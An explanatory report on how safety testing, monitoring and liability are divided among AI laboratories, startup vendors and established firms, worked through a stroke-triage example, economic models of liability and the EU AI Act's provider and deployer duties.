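# Dividing safety responsibility between established firms and the AI startups that supply their models

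## The companies involved and the safety work to be divided

Many hospitals, banks, insurers and employers now buy artificial intelligence, or products that contain it, from specialist companies. Those specialists often start from a general-purpose model trained by a large laboratory such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A single medical alert or loan decision can therefore involve three or more companies. Any of them could test the model, and any of them might have to pay if it fails, so they need a way to decide who does what.

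Finance has some of the clearest figures on how often firms use AI from outside suppliers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and 63% of the financial firms said they ran internal workflows on outside foundation models (large models trained for general use). In Britain, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses at financial firms, up from 17% two years earlier. By 2026, third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). That figure covers only the most important systems, so it isn't directly comparable with the Bank of England's, but it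 gives little sign that third-party use has fallen.

### Four positions in the chain

The supply chain starts with the base-model developer, the laboratory that trains the general-purpose model. The vendor, often a startup, adapts that model to a particular job. The incumbent is an established firm in a regulated sector that sells or uses a product built on the vendor's model. The chain ends with the people the output affects, such as patients, borrowers or job applicants. It is often longer than this, since a cloud company may host the laboratory's model for the vendor. The EU AI Act's legal roles of provider and deployer do not correspond one-to-one to these positions.

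Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use a similar scheme and set out what each party knows. The laboratory knows its model's limitations and known failure modes, but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and technically weaker, yet it customises the model for the setting where harm occurs. (Reed and colleagues call this company the "deployer", a word the AI Act uses for the organisation using the system.) The firm using the result understands its own use best, but may not know about failures that the laboratory or the adapting company has already found. The person affected had no part in developing, adapting or using the system, and cannot test it.

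*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the usual reasons why incumbents don't build their own models: an advanced model takes large amounts of relevant data, scarce expertise in training and testing, and a great deal of computing power. Connecting to another company's finished model takes far less. Most specialist vendors similarly rent their infrastructure from a larger company. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that British regulators expect firms to buy in more as models grow more complex and outsourcing gets cheaper.

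Buying has a drawback for safety, however. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation may replace its technical know-how with licence management, and then be unable to judge which product suits it or whether it needs one at all.

### A stroke-triage product

Suppose an established medical-device company sells hospitals a stroke-triage product under its own name. The software analyzes emergency patients' brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. The company licenses the model from a vendor with 40 staff. The vendor made it by fine-tuning a large laboratory's general-purpose model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case scans with known diagnoses.

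The device company pays the vendor €400,000 a year, and the vendor has €3 million in assets. A serious failure, such as a fault that delays treatment for several patients before anyone notices, would cost €20 million. The vendor's assets would cover 15% of that loss, and its fees from the device company would take fifty years to equal it.

Both the device company and the hospital are incumbents here, one as seller and the other as user. They hold quite different information.

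### Six safety tasks

Making such a product safe and keeping it safe consists of six tasks. The table shows who is best placed to do each one in the stroke example.

| Task | Who holds the data | Who has the access | Who has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Validating the adapted model for stroke triage | Vendor, using scans from hospitals | Vendor | Vendor, with stroke specialists |
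| Local validation | Hospital | Hospital, once it has the product | Larger hospitals; elsewhere the device company or vendor |
| Testing how staff use it | Hospital | Hospital | Device company and hospital |
| Monitoring | Hospital (diagnoses), vendor (outputs), laboratory (changes to the base model) | Divided in the same way | Vendor for statistics, hospital for clinical review |
| Reporting incidents | Hospital, usually first | Vendor and laboratory, for tracing the cause | Device company, with the vendor |

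Testing the base model means finding out what it can do and how it fails before anyone builds on it. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, describe three methods for health uses: multiple-choice medical exams, automatic grading of free-text answers by a second model, and review by human experts. They caution that exam questions may have leaked into the training data and that a fixed set of questions leaves out much of what happens in practice, so a good score is only a starting point. For example, a laboratory could know that its model passes a medical licensing exam without knowing how well it finds a small bleed on images from an old scanner.

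Next the vendor has to show that the fine-tuned model does its one job. It can't simply reuse the laboratory's results, because fine-tuning changes the model, and Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold for the combined system. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want pass marks that reflect the clinical risk of each application rather than a universal cutoff. For stroke triage, that means deciding how many missed strokes to tolerate against how many false alarms. The vendor has the model and the engineers, but hospitals hold the scans with confirmed diagnoses. Vendors in finance report a similar dependence on clients. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 72% of them cited the quality and completeness of clients' data as a problem, and 41% cited restrictions on sharing it.

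Local validation is testing on the data, people and workflow of the place where the model will run. The hospital has nearly everything this requires, including its own scanners, its own mix of patients and, eventually, the diagnoses. One method is a silent trial, in which the product runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output, and someone later compares that output with the patients' eventual diagnoses. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a guide to medical AI designed with lawyers, recommends that a hospital ask for error measures tied to concrete harms before it buys, make them a condition of the contract, and then check during a trial that they match the harms doctors are seeing. For stroke, one such measure would be minutes of delay to treatment. This work takes statisticians and staff time, which a small hospital may not have. If the results are disappointing, the hospital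 cannot inspect the model to find out why.

A product can pass these tests and still do harm through the way people work with it. If radiologists come to trust the list, a stroke that the software misses may wait longer than it would have before the product arrived, even though the model is as accurate as it was in testing. Detecting this requires watching staff use the product over weeks or months, which only the hospital can arrange. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites a review in which 83% of evaluations concentrated on technical correctness and only 5% examined behaviour over longer periods.

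Monitoring, which means checking performance and harm once the model is in use, is the hardest of the six to assign. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would have the product's developers track drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or habits change) while the organisations that adopt it check that the clinical workflow stays safe. That split seems sensible, though most of them work for Google, which has an interest in how the duties are divided. It also depends on the two sides sharing data, which they concede often doesn't happen. In the stroke example, the vendor may see every output, but the hospital's records show only later whether the patient had a stroke. The laboratory holds further evidence in the logs at the model's end, but Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a company using a model over the internet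 typically has no access to them.

In practice, there may be no systematic monitoring. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, and even tools with a plan may not be monitored.

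When something goes wrong, the hospital is likely to see it first. It may not recognise a software fault, though, because a late diagnosis has many ordinary causes. The complaint goes to the device company, whose name is on the product, and the vendor can try to reproduce the error. Only the laboratory can notice that unrelated customers have hit the same problem. Schnurr includes such incidents in what suppliers may need to pass on.

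### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation will generally know the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with in turn, but it may know nothing about the chain beyond them.

In the stroke example, the hospital is three steps from the laboratory. The hospital knows the device company and may have heard of the vendor, while the laboratory knows the vendor and may know of the device company. Neither knows about the other, although the laboratory knows most about how the model was made and the hospital knows most about the patients.

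A company can know who its supplier is without knowing what that supplier did. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before the user's input. Each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but can't see the others, though the model acts on all of them together. If the laboratory, the vendor and the device company each wrote a few lines about when to express doubt, none of them could read the full set of instructions behind a given alert.

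Cobbe and colleagues argue that a proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and where it will run. In many cases no single actor knows both, which in their view makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". Their argument is conceptual and isn't supported by measurements, and it seems to me too general for a product with one declared purpose.

The vendor and the device company know that this model will read emergency brain scans, so they can plan their tests around that use. The limits of foresight matter more for the laboratory, which serves customers of every kind, and for the hospital.

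Schnurr is more hopeful that companies can share information. He proposes that each company pass what is relevant to the next one in the supply chain, under their existing contracts. Suppliers would volunteer some of it, such as notice of an update, and buyers would ask for the rest. A hospital's supplier would not have to track down and sign agreements with companies it has never heard of. But one uncooperative company can keep information from everyone further down the chain. Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses of their products, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it.

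When information isn't passed along the supply chain, companies can more easily blame one another. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly point to another part of the chain. The result is an accountability gap, where a safety task goes undone or no party answers for a harm because each could point to another. The parties also don't agree in advance on who should answer. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of the financial firms and 16% of the vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

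### Who depends on whom

Until recently there was little systematic evidence on how these chains fit together. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to provide some in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November. They started from 36 developers of large models, searched the web month by month for deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked.

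Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most connected organisations in the data. Counting only supply relationships, Google reached 1,019 other organisations within two steps, Anthropic 924 and OpenAI 852. Chip and computing suppliers such as TSMC were furthest upstream, and government bodies and corporate buyers were furthest downstream. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of all recorded ties between companies and about 85% of those involving models.

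Some of that concentration comes from the method, since every search began with one of the 36 developers. The study also counts reported relationships without measuring the money or dependence involved. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but one of their three measures, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration, rose, which indicates less concentration. Coverage is thinnest far from the big laboratories, so a private contract between a 40-person vendor and a device maker might well never appear in the data.

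It still seems plausible that, broadly, many companies rely on a few laboratories, and this affects the division of safety work in two ways. First, a fault in a base model can reach many products at once, and Cobbe and colleagues note that the companies downstream may not learn of it until something behaves oddly. Second, the laboratories have more bargaining power. The stroke vendor can't do without its laboratory, which would lose very little if the vendor left, and smaller customers generally get a standard contract. The vendor can ask the laboratory for test results on brain scans but has little power to insist on them.

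## What economic theory says about who should test

Economists of accident law have long studied who should pay to prevent a harm when several parties could prevent it. The stroke vendor and its partners face a case of this problem. Economists usually assume that a company will test if the test costs less than the losses the company expects to avoid. The answer therefore depends on who can prevent the harm cheaply and who would lose enough from it to make testing worthwhile.

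### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and to act on the result. They contrasted this with the Learned Hand test, an American formula for negligence, in which a court makes the comparison itself after the accident and finds a party careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under their proposal, the court decides only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that party pays whether or not it was careless.

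Suppose the stroke-triage model has a 2% chance of causing the €20 million failure in one year, and the vendor can cut that to 1% with a €150,000 test on scans from several hospitals. The test lowers the expected loss from €400,000 to €200,000, so it is worth its price. The hospital might get the same reduction by paying a second radiologist to read every scan, but if that cost €600,000, it would exceed the €200,000 in expected losses it prevented. The vendor is therefore the cheapest avoider of this failure.

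The party best placed to prevent a failure depends on the failure. Only the hospital can easily find out that its radiologists have stopped checking the bottom of the list, and the laboratory can most easily warn everyone before it changes the base model. A rule that named one cheapest avoider for the whole product would give the others no reason to do their part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to AI chains, arguing that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party not exposed to liability will tend to underinvest in reducing it. In one of its examples, a human supervisor is liable for approving a system's last step, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

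*Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of AI agents that act on a customer's account, also divides responsibility by type of risk. The agent's supplier would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. This division is a suggestion, since the study's formal model doesn't produce a liability rule. It would also be hard to apply where the companies don't know enough about the rest of the chain to tell whose risk it was.

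### A vendor with little to lose

Making the cheapest avoider liable has the intended effect only if that party can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes parties that are "judgment proof", meaning they lack the assets to pay the damages a court awards. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

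In Shavell's model a party chooses an amount of care, x, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The best amount for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

The stroke vendor has €3 million, so it expects to pay €60,000 (2% of that) without the test and €30,000 with it. The vendor does not test because it would spend €150,000 to save €30,000, even though the test would reduce expected harm by €200,000. Under strict liability, where a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the vendor would need about €15 million in assets for the test to pay for itself.

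A negligence rule is somewhat better, because a party that took proper care pays nothing. If courts accepted the test as proper care, a vendor that ran it would avoid its entire expected payment rather than half, and the test would be worth its price once the vendor had €7.5 million in assets. Shavell found that negligence generally has this advantage, but he treated care as effort that doesn't use up money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, reports the opposite ranking when care costs money. The ranking doesn't reverse in the stroke example, which has one test at a fixed price and a court that is certain to recognise it. A vendor with €3 million wouldn't run the test under either rule.

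Shavell pointed out that judgment-proof firms also take up too many risky activities. When the vendor decides whether to enter the stroke market, it counts only €60,000 of the €400,000 expected harm.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that empirical studies of environmental liability strongly support the judgment-proof effect. For AI, the case rests mostly on the companies' finances. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services "a classic judgment-proof problem" because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. That is a reason to expect these companies to test too little, but it doesn't measure how much they test.

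### Moving the liability to the device company

One remedy Shavell considered is to extend liability to a second party that has a relationship with the one causing the harm. He expected this to reduce risk to the extent that the second party has assets at stake and can control the first party's behavior.

Suppose the device company has ample assets and must pay the full €20 million. The test is now worth €200,000 to the company, so it can offer the vendor an extra €150,000 to run it. The vendor breaks even if it runs the test, but keeps the €150,000 if it skips the test and fakes the report. The product looks the same either way, and most likely nothing will go wrong that year.

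A device company that can't tell whether the vendor has tested its model should expect the vendor to skip the test, so it won't pay for one. Holding the device company liable then compensates the patients but leaves the risk at 2%. Letting it recover what it can from the vendor changes little, because it would get back at most €3 million and the vendor would still be about €120,000 better off not testing.

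The device company can't solve this by paying for results either, because failures are too rare to show whether the vendor did the testing. The test raises the chance of a year without a failure from 98% to 99%. For that one percentage point to be worth €150,000 to the vendor, the bonus for a failure-free year would have to be €15 million, while the vendor's annual fee is €400,000.

The device company therefore needs evidence of the test itself, such as the list of scans and the model's output on each, or a rerun on scans the vendor has never had. This is worth up to €50,000 to the device company, because the test saves that much more than it costs. The company does not need to check every time. If a vendor caught without a valid test lost its €400,000 fee, a 37.5% chance of a check would be enough to deter it, and each check could then cost up to about €133,000. The device company could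 also run the test itself, if it can get access to the model and do the work for less than €200,000.

The same condition applies to insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

### Several companies, one result

The analysis so far has assumed that only the vendor's work affects the risk. In most supply chains, several companies affect it, and an outsider sees only the combined result. Holmstrom (1982) analysed this situation for people who work jointly in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's lecture notes on the model, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give its two central conditions: pay can depend only on the team's total output, and the members' shares must add up to that output.

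Under those conditions, at least one member will do too little work. A member who does extra work bears its whole cost but receives only a share of what it adds. Each member would do the right amount only if it received the full value of every extra euro of output, but the members have only one euro to divide among them.

Accident losses work the same way. Suppose the device company could run its own test of how radiologists use the list, which would also cost €150,000 and prevent €200,000 in expected harm. Suppose too that both companies can pay in full and have agreed to split any loss equally. Each test then saves the company that runs it only €100,000, so neither company tests. If the vendor bore the whole loss, it would run its test, but the device company would have no reason to run its own.

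Holmstrom's solution was to bring in an outsider, so that the companies' payments no longer have to equal the loss. After a failure, each company would pay the full €20 million. Patients would receive €20 million, and the other €20 million could go to the state as a fine. Each company would then have the full €200,000 incentive to test. Joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, does not give each company that full incentive, because the companies' payments still add up to the loss.

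Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when the team's members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, can succeed in more circumstances than any other contract whose payments balance. But a penalty far above €3 million has little effect on the stroke vendor, whoever designs it. Holmstrom also studied monitoring, which is valuable when it is informative. In the stroke example, informative monitoring means records that show which company did its work.

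### Bargaining between a laboratory and a specialist

The theories above are decades old and describe accidents and teams in general, while *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models companies that adapt general-purpose AI. Its two players, a generalist (the laboratory) and a specialist (the vendor), first agree how to split the revenue. The laboratory then develops the technology to some level of performance at its own cost, and the vendor either improves it further, also at its own cost, or sells it as it is. Revenue depends on the final level of performance. In one illustration, the players agree on an 80/20 split, the laboratory reaches a level of 21 and the vendor raises it to 25. The product earns 25, so the laboratory gets 20 and the vendor gets 5, before costs.

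If costs rise with the square of the improvement, each player's effort is proportional to its share of the revenue, so even a laboratory that could dictate the terms may prefer to share. If the vendor's cost of improvement is half the laboratory's, the laboratory earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue and leaving the rest as an incentive for the vendor.

Laufer and colleagues found that when there are many specialists, each falls into one of three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers stay out. A specialist will free-ride when the unmodified model earns more than its fixed costs and improving it wouldn't repay the expense. A stroke vendor that only put a new interface on a laboratory's model would be a free-rider. The 2023 economic model concerns performance and does not include accidents or a regulator.

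### How a rule for the vendor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the laboratory, the vendor or both. The two companies then agree on a revenue split, and the laboratory invests before the vendor does. If either withdraws, both get nothing.

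In the simplest version safety is the only thing that matters to revenue. Write s₀ for the safety level the laboratory reaches, s₁ for the final level, δ for the laboratory's share of revenue, r for the revenue each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ for the two companies' costs. The payoffs are:

Laboratory: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

Vendor: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

The table gives the outcomes when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally.

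| Rule | Laboratory's level | Final safety | Laboratory's payoff | Vendor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Vendor must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Vendor must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Laboratory must reach 0.5, vendor 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25. Once the vendor must deliver 0.49 by law, the laboratory can stop investing in safety, because the vendor will make up the difference rather than lose the product. The laboratory gives up a tiny amount of revenue and saves all its safety costs. The vendor does nearly twice as much work as before and earns almost nothing. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule.

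A floor of 0.49 lowers safety by only 2%. But with an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the loss can approach a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the game, every split that gives both companies a share has some floor that lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the laboratory takes more of the revenue. In their worked example, the companies also renegotiate the split once the floor is in place, and the laboratory's share rises from half to about 88%, which leaves the vendor with no profit.

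A weak rule, which sets a floor below the level the companies would have reached anyway, can reduce safety only if it leaves the laboratory free to cut back. A higher floor can't reduce safety as long as the companies stay in the market. When the regulator sets suitable floors for both companies, as in the last row, safety doubles and both earn more.

The laboratory and the vendor don't reach that outcome on their own because neither can trust the other to do the extra work. Once the laboratory has invested, the vendor does better by contributing less than it promised, and the laboratory knows this in advance. The rule makes both promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

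They then solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both performance and safety, varying the floors and the revenue split. Both effects appeared again. The harmful rules set floors just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mostly to the specialist. Because they chose the costs and revenues for simplicity, the results can't show how often real rules fall in the harmful range.

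### Competing buyers

A more recent model casts doubt on the backfiring result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one laboratory that sells access to several firms competing for the same customers. The laboratory invests in safety first, for example by collecting training data, and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then invest in safety themselves and compete. Only the firms lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen, but the laboratory cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

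The firms' own data fits their tasks better, but the laboratory's data helps all of them. When the laboratory invests more, each firm cuts its own effort by just enough to cancel the benefit it gets, until it invests nothing. Total safety therefore stays the same until the firms have stopped investing, and only then does it rise.

Tsoy found that competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The laboratory, however, may spend too little, because it pays for the whole investment but gets only part of the benefit through bargaining, a problem close to Holmstrom's. The firms would collectively be willing to pay the laboratory to invest more, but this doesn't happen when they negotiate fees separately.

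In this model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the laboratory or to the firms. A weak standard for the firms changes nothing, and a stronger one leads the laboratory to invest the same amount or more. But an overly strict standard can cause firms to give up the AI model or the laboratory to leave the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference from the 2025 result to that model's simple quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. In the 2025 game, the companies fix the revenue split before the laboratory invests, so the laboratory can invest less and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the laboratory negotiates its fee after it invests, and a firm that has to do more of the safety work itself will pay less for access.

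It is therefore too early to conclude that rules aimed at vendors generally backfire. Both models support placing some duty on the laboratory, because in each the laboratory may do less than would benefit the companies jointly.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

Laufer and colleagues assume in the 2025 paper that everyone who stays in the market meets the standard and that revenue rises with actual safety, so someone must be able to see how safe the product is. Tsoy likewise assumes perfect enforcement. In the stroke example, the device company can't tell whether a test took place. If a regulator couldn't tell either, the result could be worse than in the backfiring game. The laboratory would cut back because it expected the vendor to make up the difference, and the vendor would claim to have done so without doing it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) expect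 the gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers to widen as companies adopt agents that act with little supervision.

The games also have only one laboratory, although Laufer and colleagues allow for several specialists. Cen and colleagues describe the real supply chain as a network in which a company can supply some firms and buy from others. A vendor that can switch laboratories has some protection, since a laboratory that cuts its safety work might lose the vendor's business. When a product combines many companies' components, each company has less incentive to do safety work because it bears a smaller share of any loss.

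The most serious omission from the judgment-proof calculation is reputation. The vendor's owners can lose the company's future profits as well as the €3 million it has now. If investors value the startup at more than €15 million and a failure would destroy it, the owners have reason to run the test even under strict liability. A vendor that expects to run out of cash within months has no such reason. The reputational threat also depends on people tracing the failure to the vendor's model, even though the product carries the device company's name.

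## Who counts as provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, much of the legal responsibility for a product's safety also depends on whose name is on it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most testing duties on one company in the supply chain, the provider. The provider is usually the company that sells the system under its own name, so a company can have these duties even if it didn't build the model.

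Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, including American laboratories.

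The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment before sale under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Others are high-risk because they serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a borrower is creditworthy. The stroke-triage product is high-risk under Annex I because EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs a diagnosis. It is probably also high-risk under Annex III, which lists triage systems for emergency patients.

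### What each role has to do

Article 16 lists the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's. Both refer to other articles for the detail, which the table includes.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Manage risks, check the training and test data, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, complete the conformity assessment | None |
| Fitting the system to the place of use | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations | Follow the instructions; ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
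| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Monitoring | Run a monitoring plan for as long as the system is in use | Watch the system, inform the provider, and suspend use if it appears to present a risk |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities and investigate | Tell the provider at once, then the seller and the authorities |
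| Records | Keep technical documentation for ten years, and logs it controls for at least six months | Keep logs it controls for at least six months |

The conformity assessment is the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a medical device, it is part of the assessment that device law already requires. Incidents involving these devices, such as a delayed stroke diagnosis, are also reported under device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

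Article 26 does not require local validation. A hospital that follows the instructions, feeds in suitable scans and assigns trained staff can comply without measuring how many strokes the product misses among its own patients. The closest requirement is to monitor the system, but that starts once the product is in use. The Act therefore leaves local validation, one of the six safety tasks, largely to the hospital's judgment, or to other rules and contracts.

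### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties when someone else takes over or changes a system. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a consolidated text on the European Commission's help site. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
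- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest way for a firm to become a provider, though the Act lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract. A device company could put its name on a vendor's finished product and leave the vendor with the provider's duties. The Act's wording doesn't settle how far such a contract would bind a regulator.

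A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that under general EU product guidance a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

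The paper's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If nobody planned for these changes in the original assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model every year on the latest applications, which could slightly change its relative accuracy across demographic groups. It might lower the cutoff for the shortlist using a setting the vendor supplied. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Each change could affect the risk, and its classification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice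 about how many future changes to cover in that assessment.

A harder example is a hospital that uses systems from different vendors. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, following a plan in its original assessment, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker validated it on, and may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has made a change that triggers a new assessment, and the law doesn't clearly assign responsibility for testing the two systems together, which is the kind of accountability gap Hopkins and colleagues described.

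### When the model is part of a physical product

Article 25(3) covers AI used as a safety component in a product that falls under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the medical-device rules. The product's manufacturer counts as the AI's provider if the AI reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later, for example as an upgrade to scanners that hospitals already own.

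The device company would be the provider if it built the stroke model into a CT scanner, even if the vendor had done all the development. Unlike the rule on rebranding, the rule for this case doesn't mention contracts that allocate the duties differently.

In 2026 the EU narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health. A triage model seems to qualify because an error could put a stroke patient at the bottom of the list, though the manufacturer might argue that the model only saves radiologists time.

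### What the other companies must hand over

A new provider may know very little about the system it has become responsible for. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate, and the EU made this duty more specific in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The earlier text spoke of "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access". The original provider must now, where relevant, supply:

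- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

None of this applies to the original provider if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 text also contained this exception. As worded, it helps only suppliers whose systems weren't high-risk to begin with. A vendor that sells a certified stroke product could hardly use it, because that product is already high-risk.

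Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system without being its provider. The provider and the supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 version explicitly adds AI models to the list of supplies, which already included tools, services and components. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

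Companies that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A programmer who publishes a free library for reading scan files therefore owes the device company nothing under this rule. A laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download is not exempt, but it is difficult to see how the duty would work, because a vendor that downloads the model may have no dealings with the laboratory beyond accepting its licence.

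The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) subject to the Act's middle level of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the stroke vendor had a turnover of €4 million, the most it could be fined is €120,000, less than the €150,000 cost of the test in the earlier example. The same limit applies if the vendor is the provider and neglects its duties under Article 16. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which would probably worry a small vendor more.

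### Later dates, and duties that may still shrink

None of the duties in Articles 16, 25 and 26 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. They said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

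The stroke product may fall under both dates. Under the amended Act, a system covered by both annexes follows the assessment procedure for its type of product, which here is the medical-device procedure. The Act doesn't specify which starting date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for December 2027.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a product before the starting date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include state-run hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements. The device company might hesitate to replace an AI model that had become less accurate if the replacement brought the whole system under the Act.

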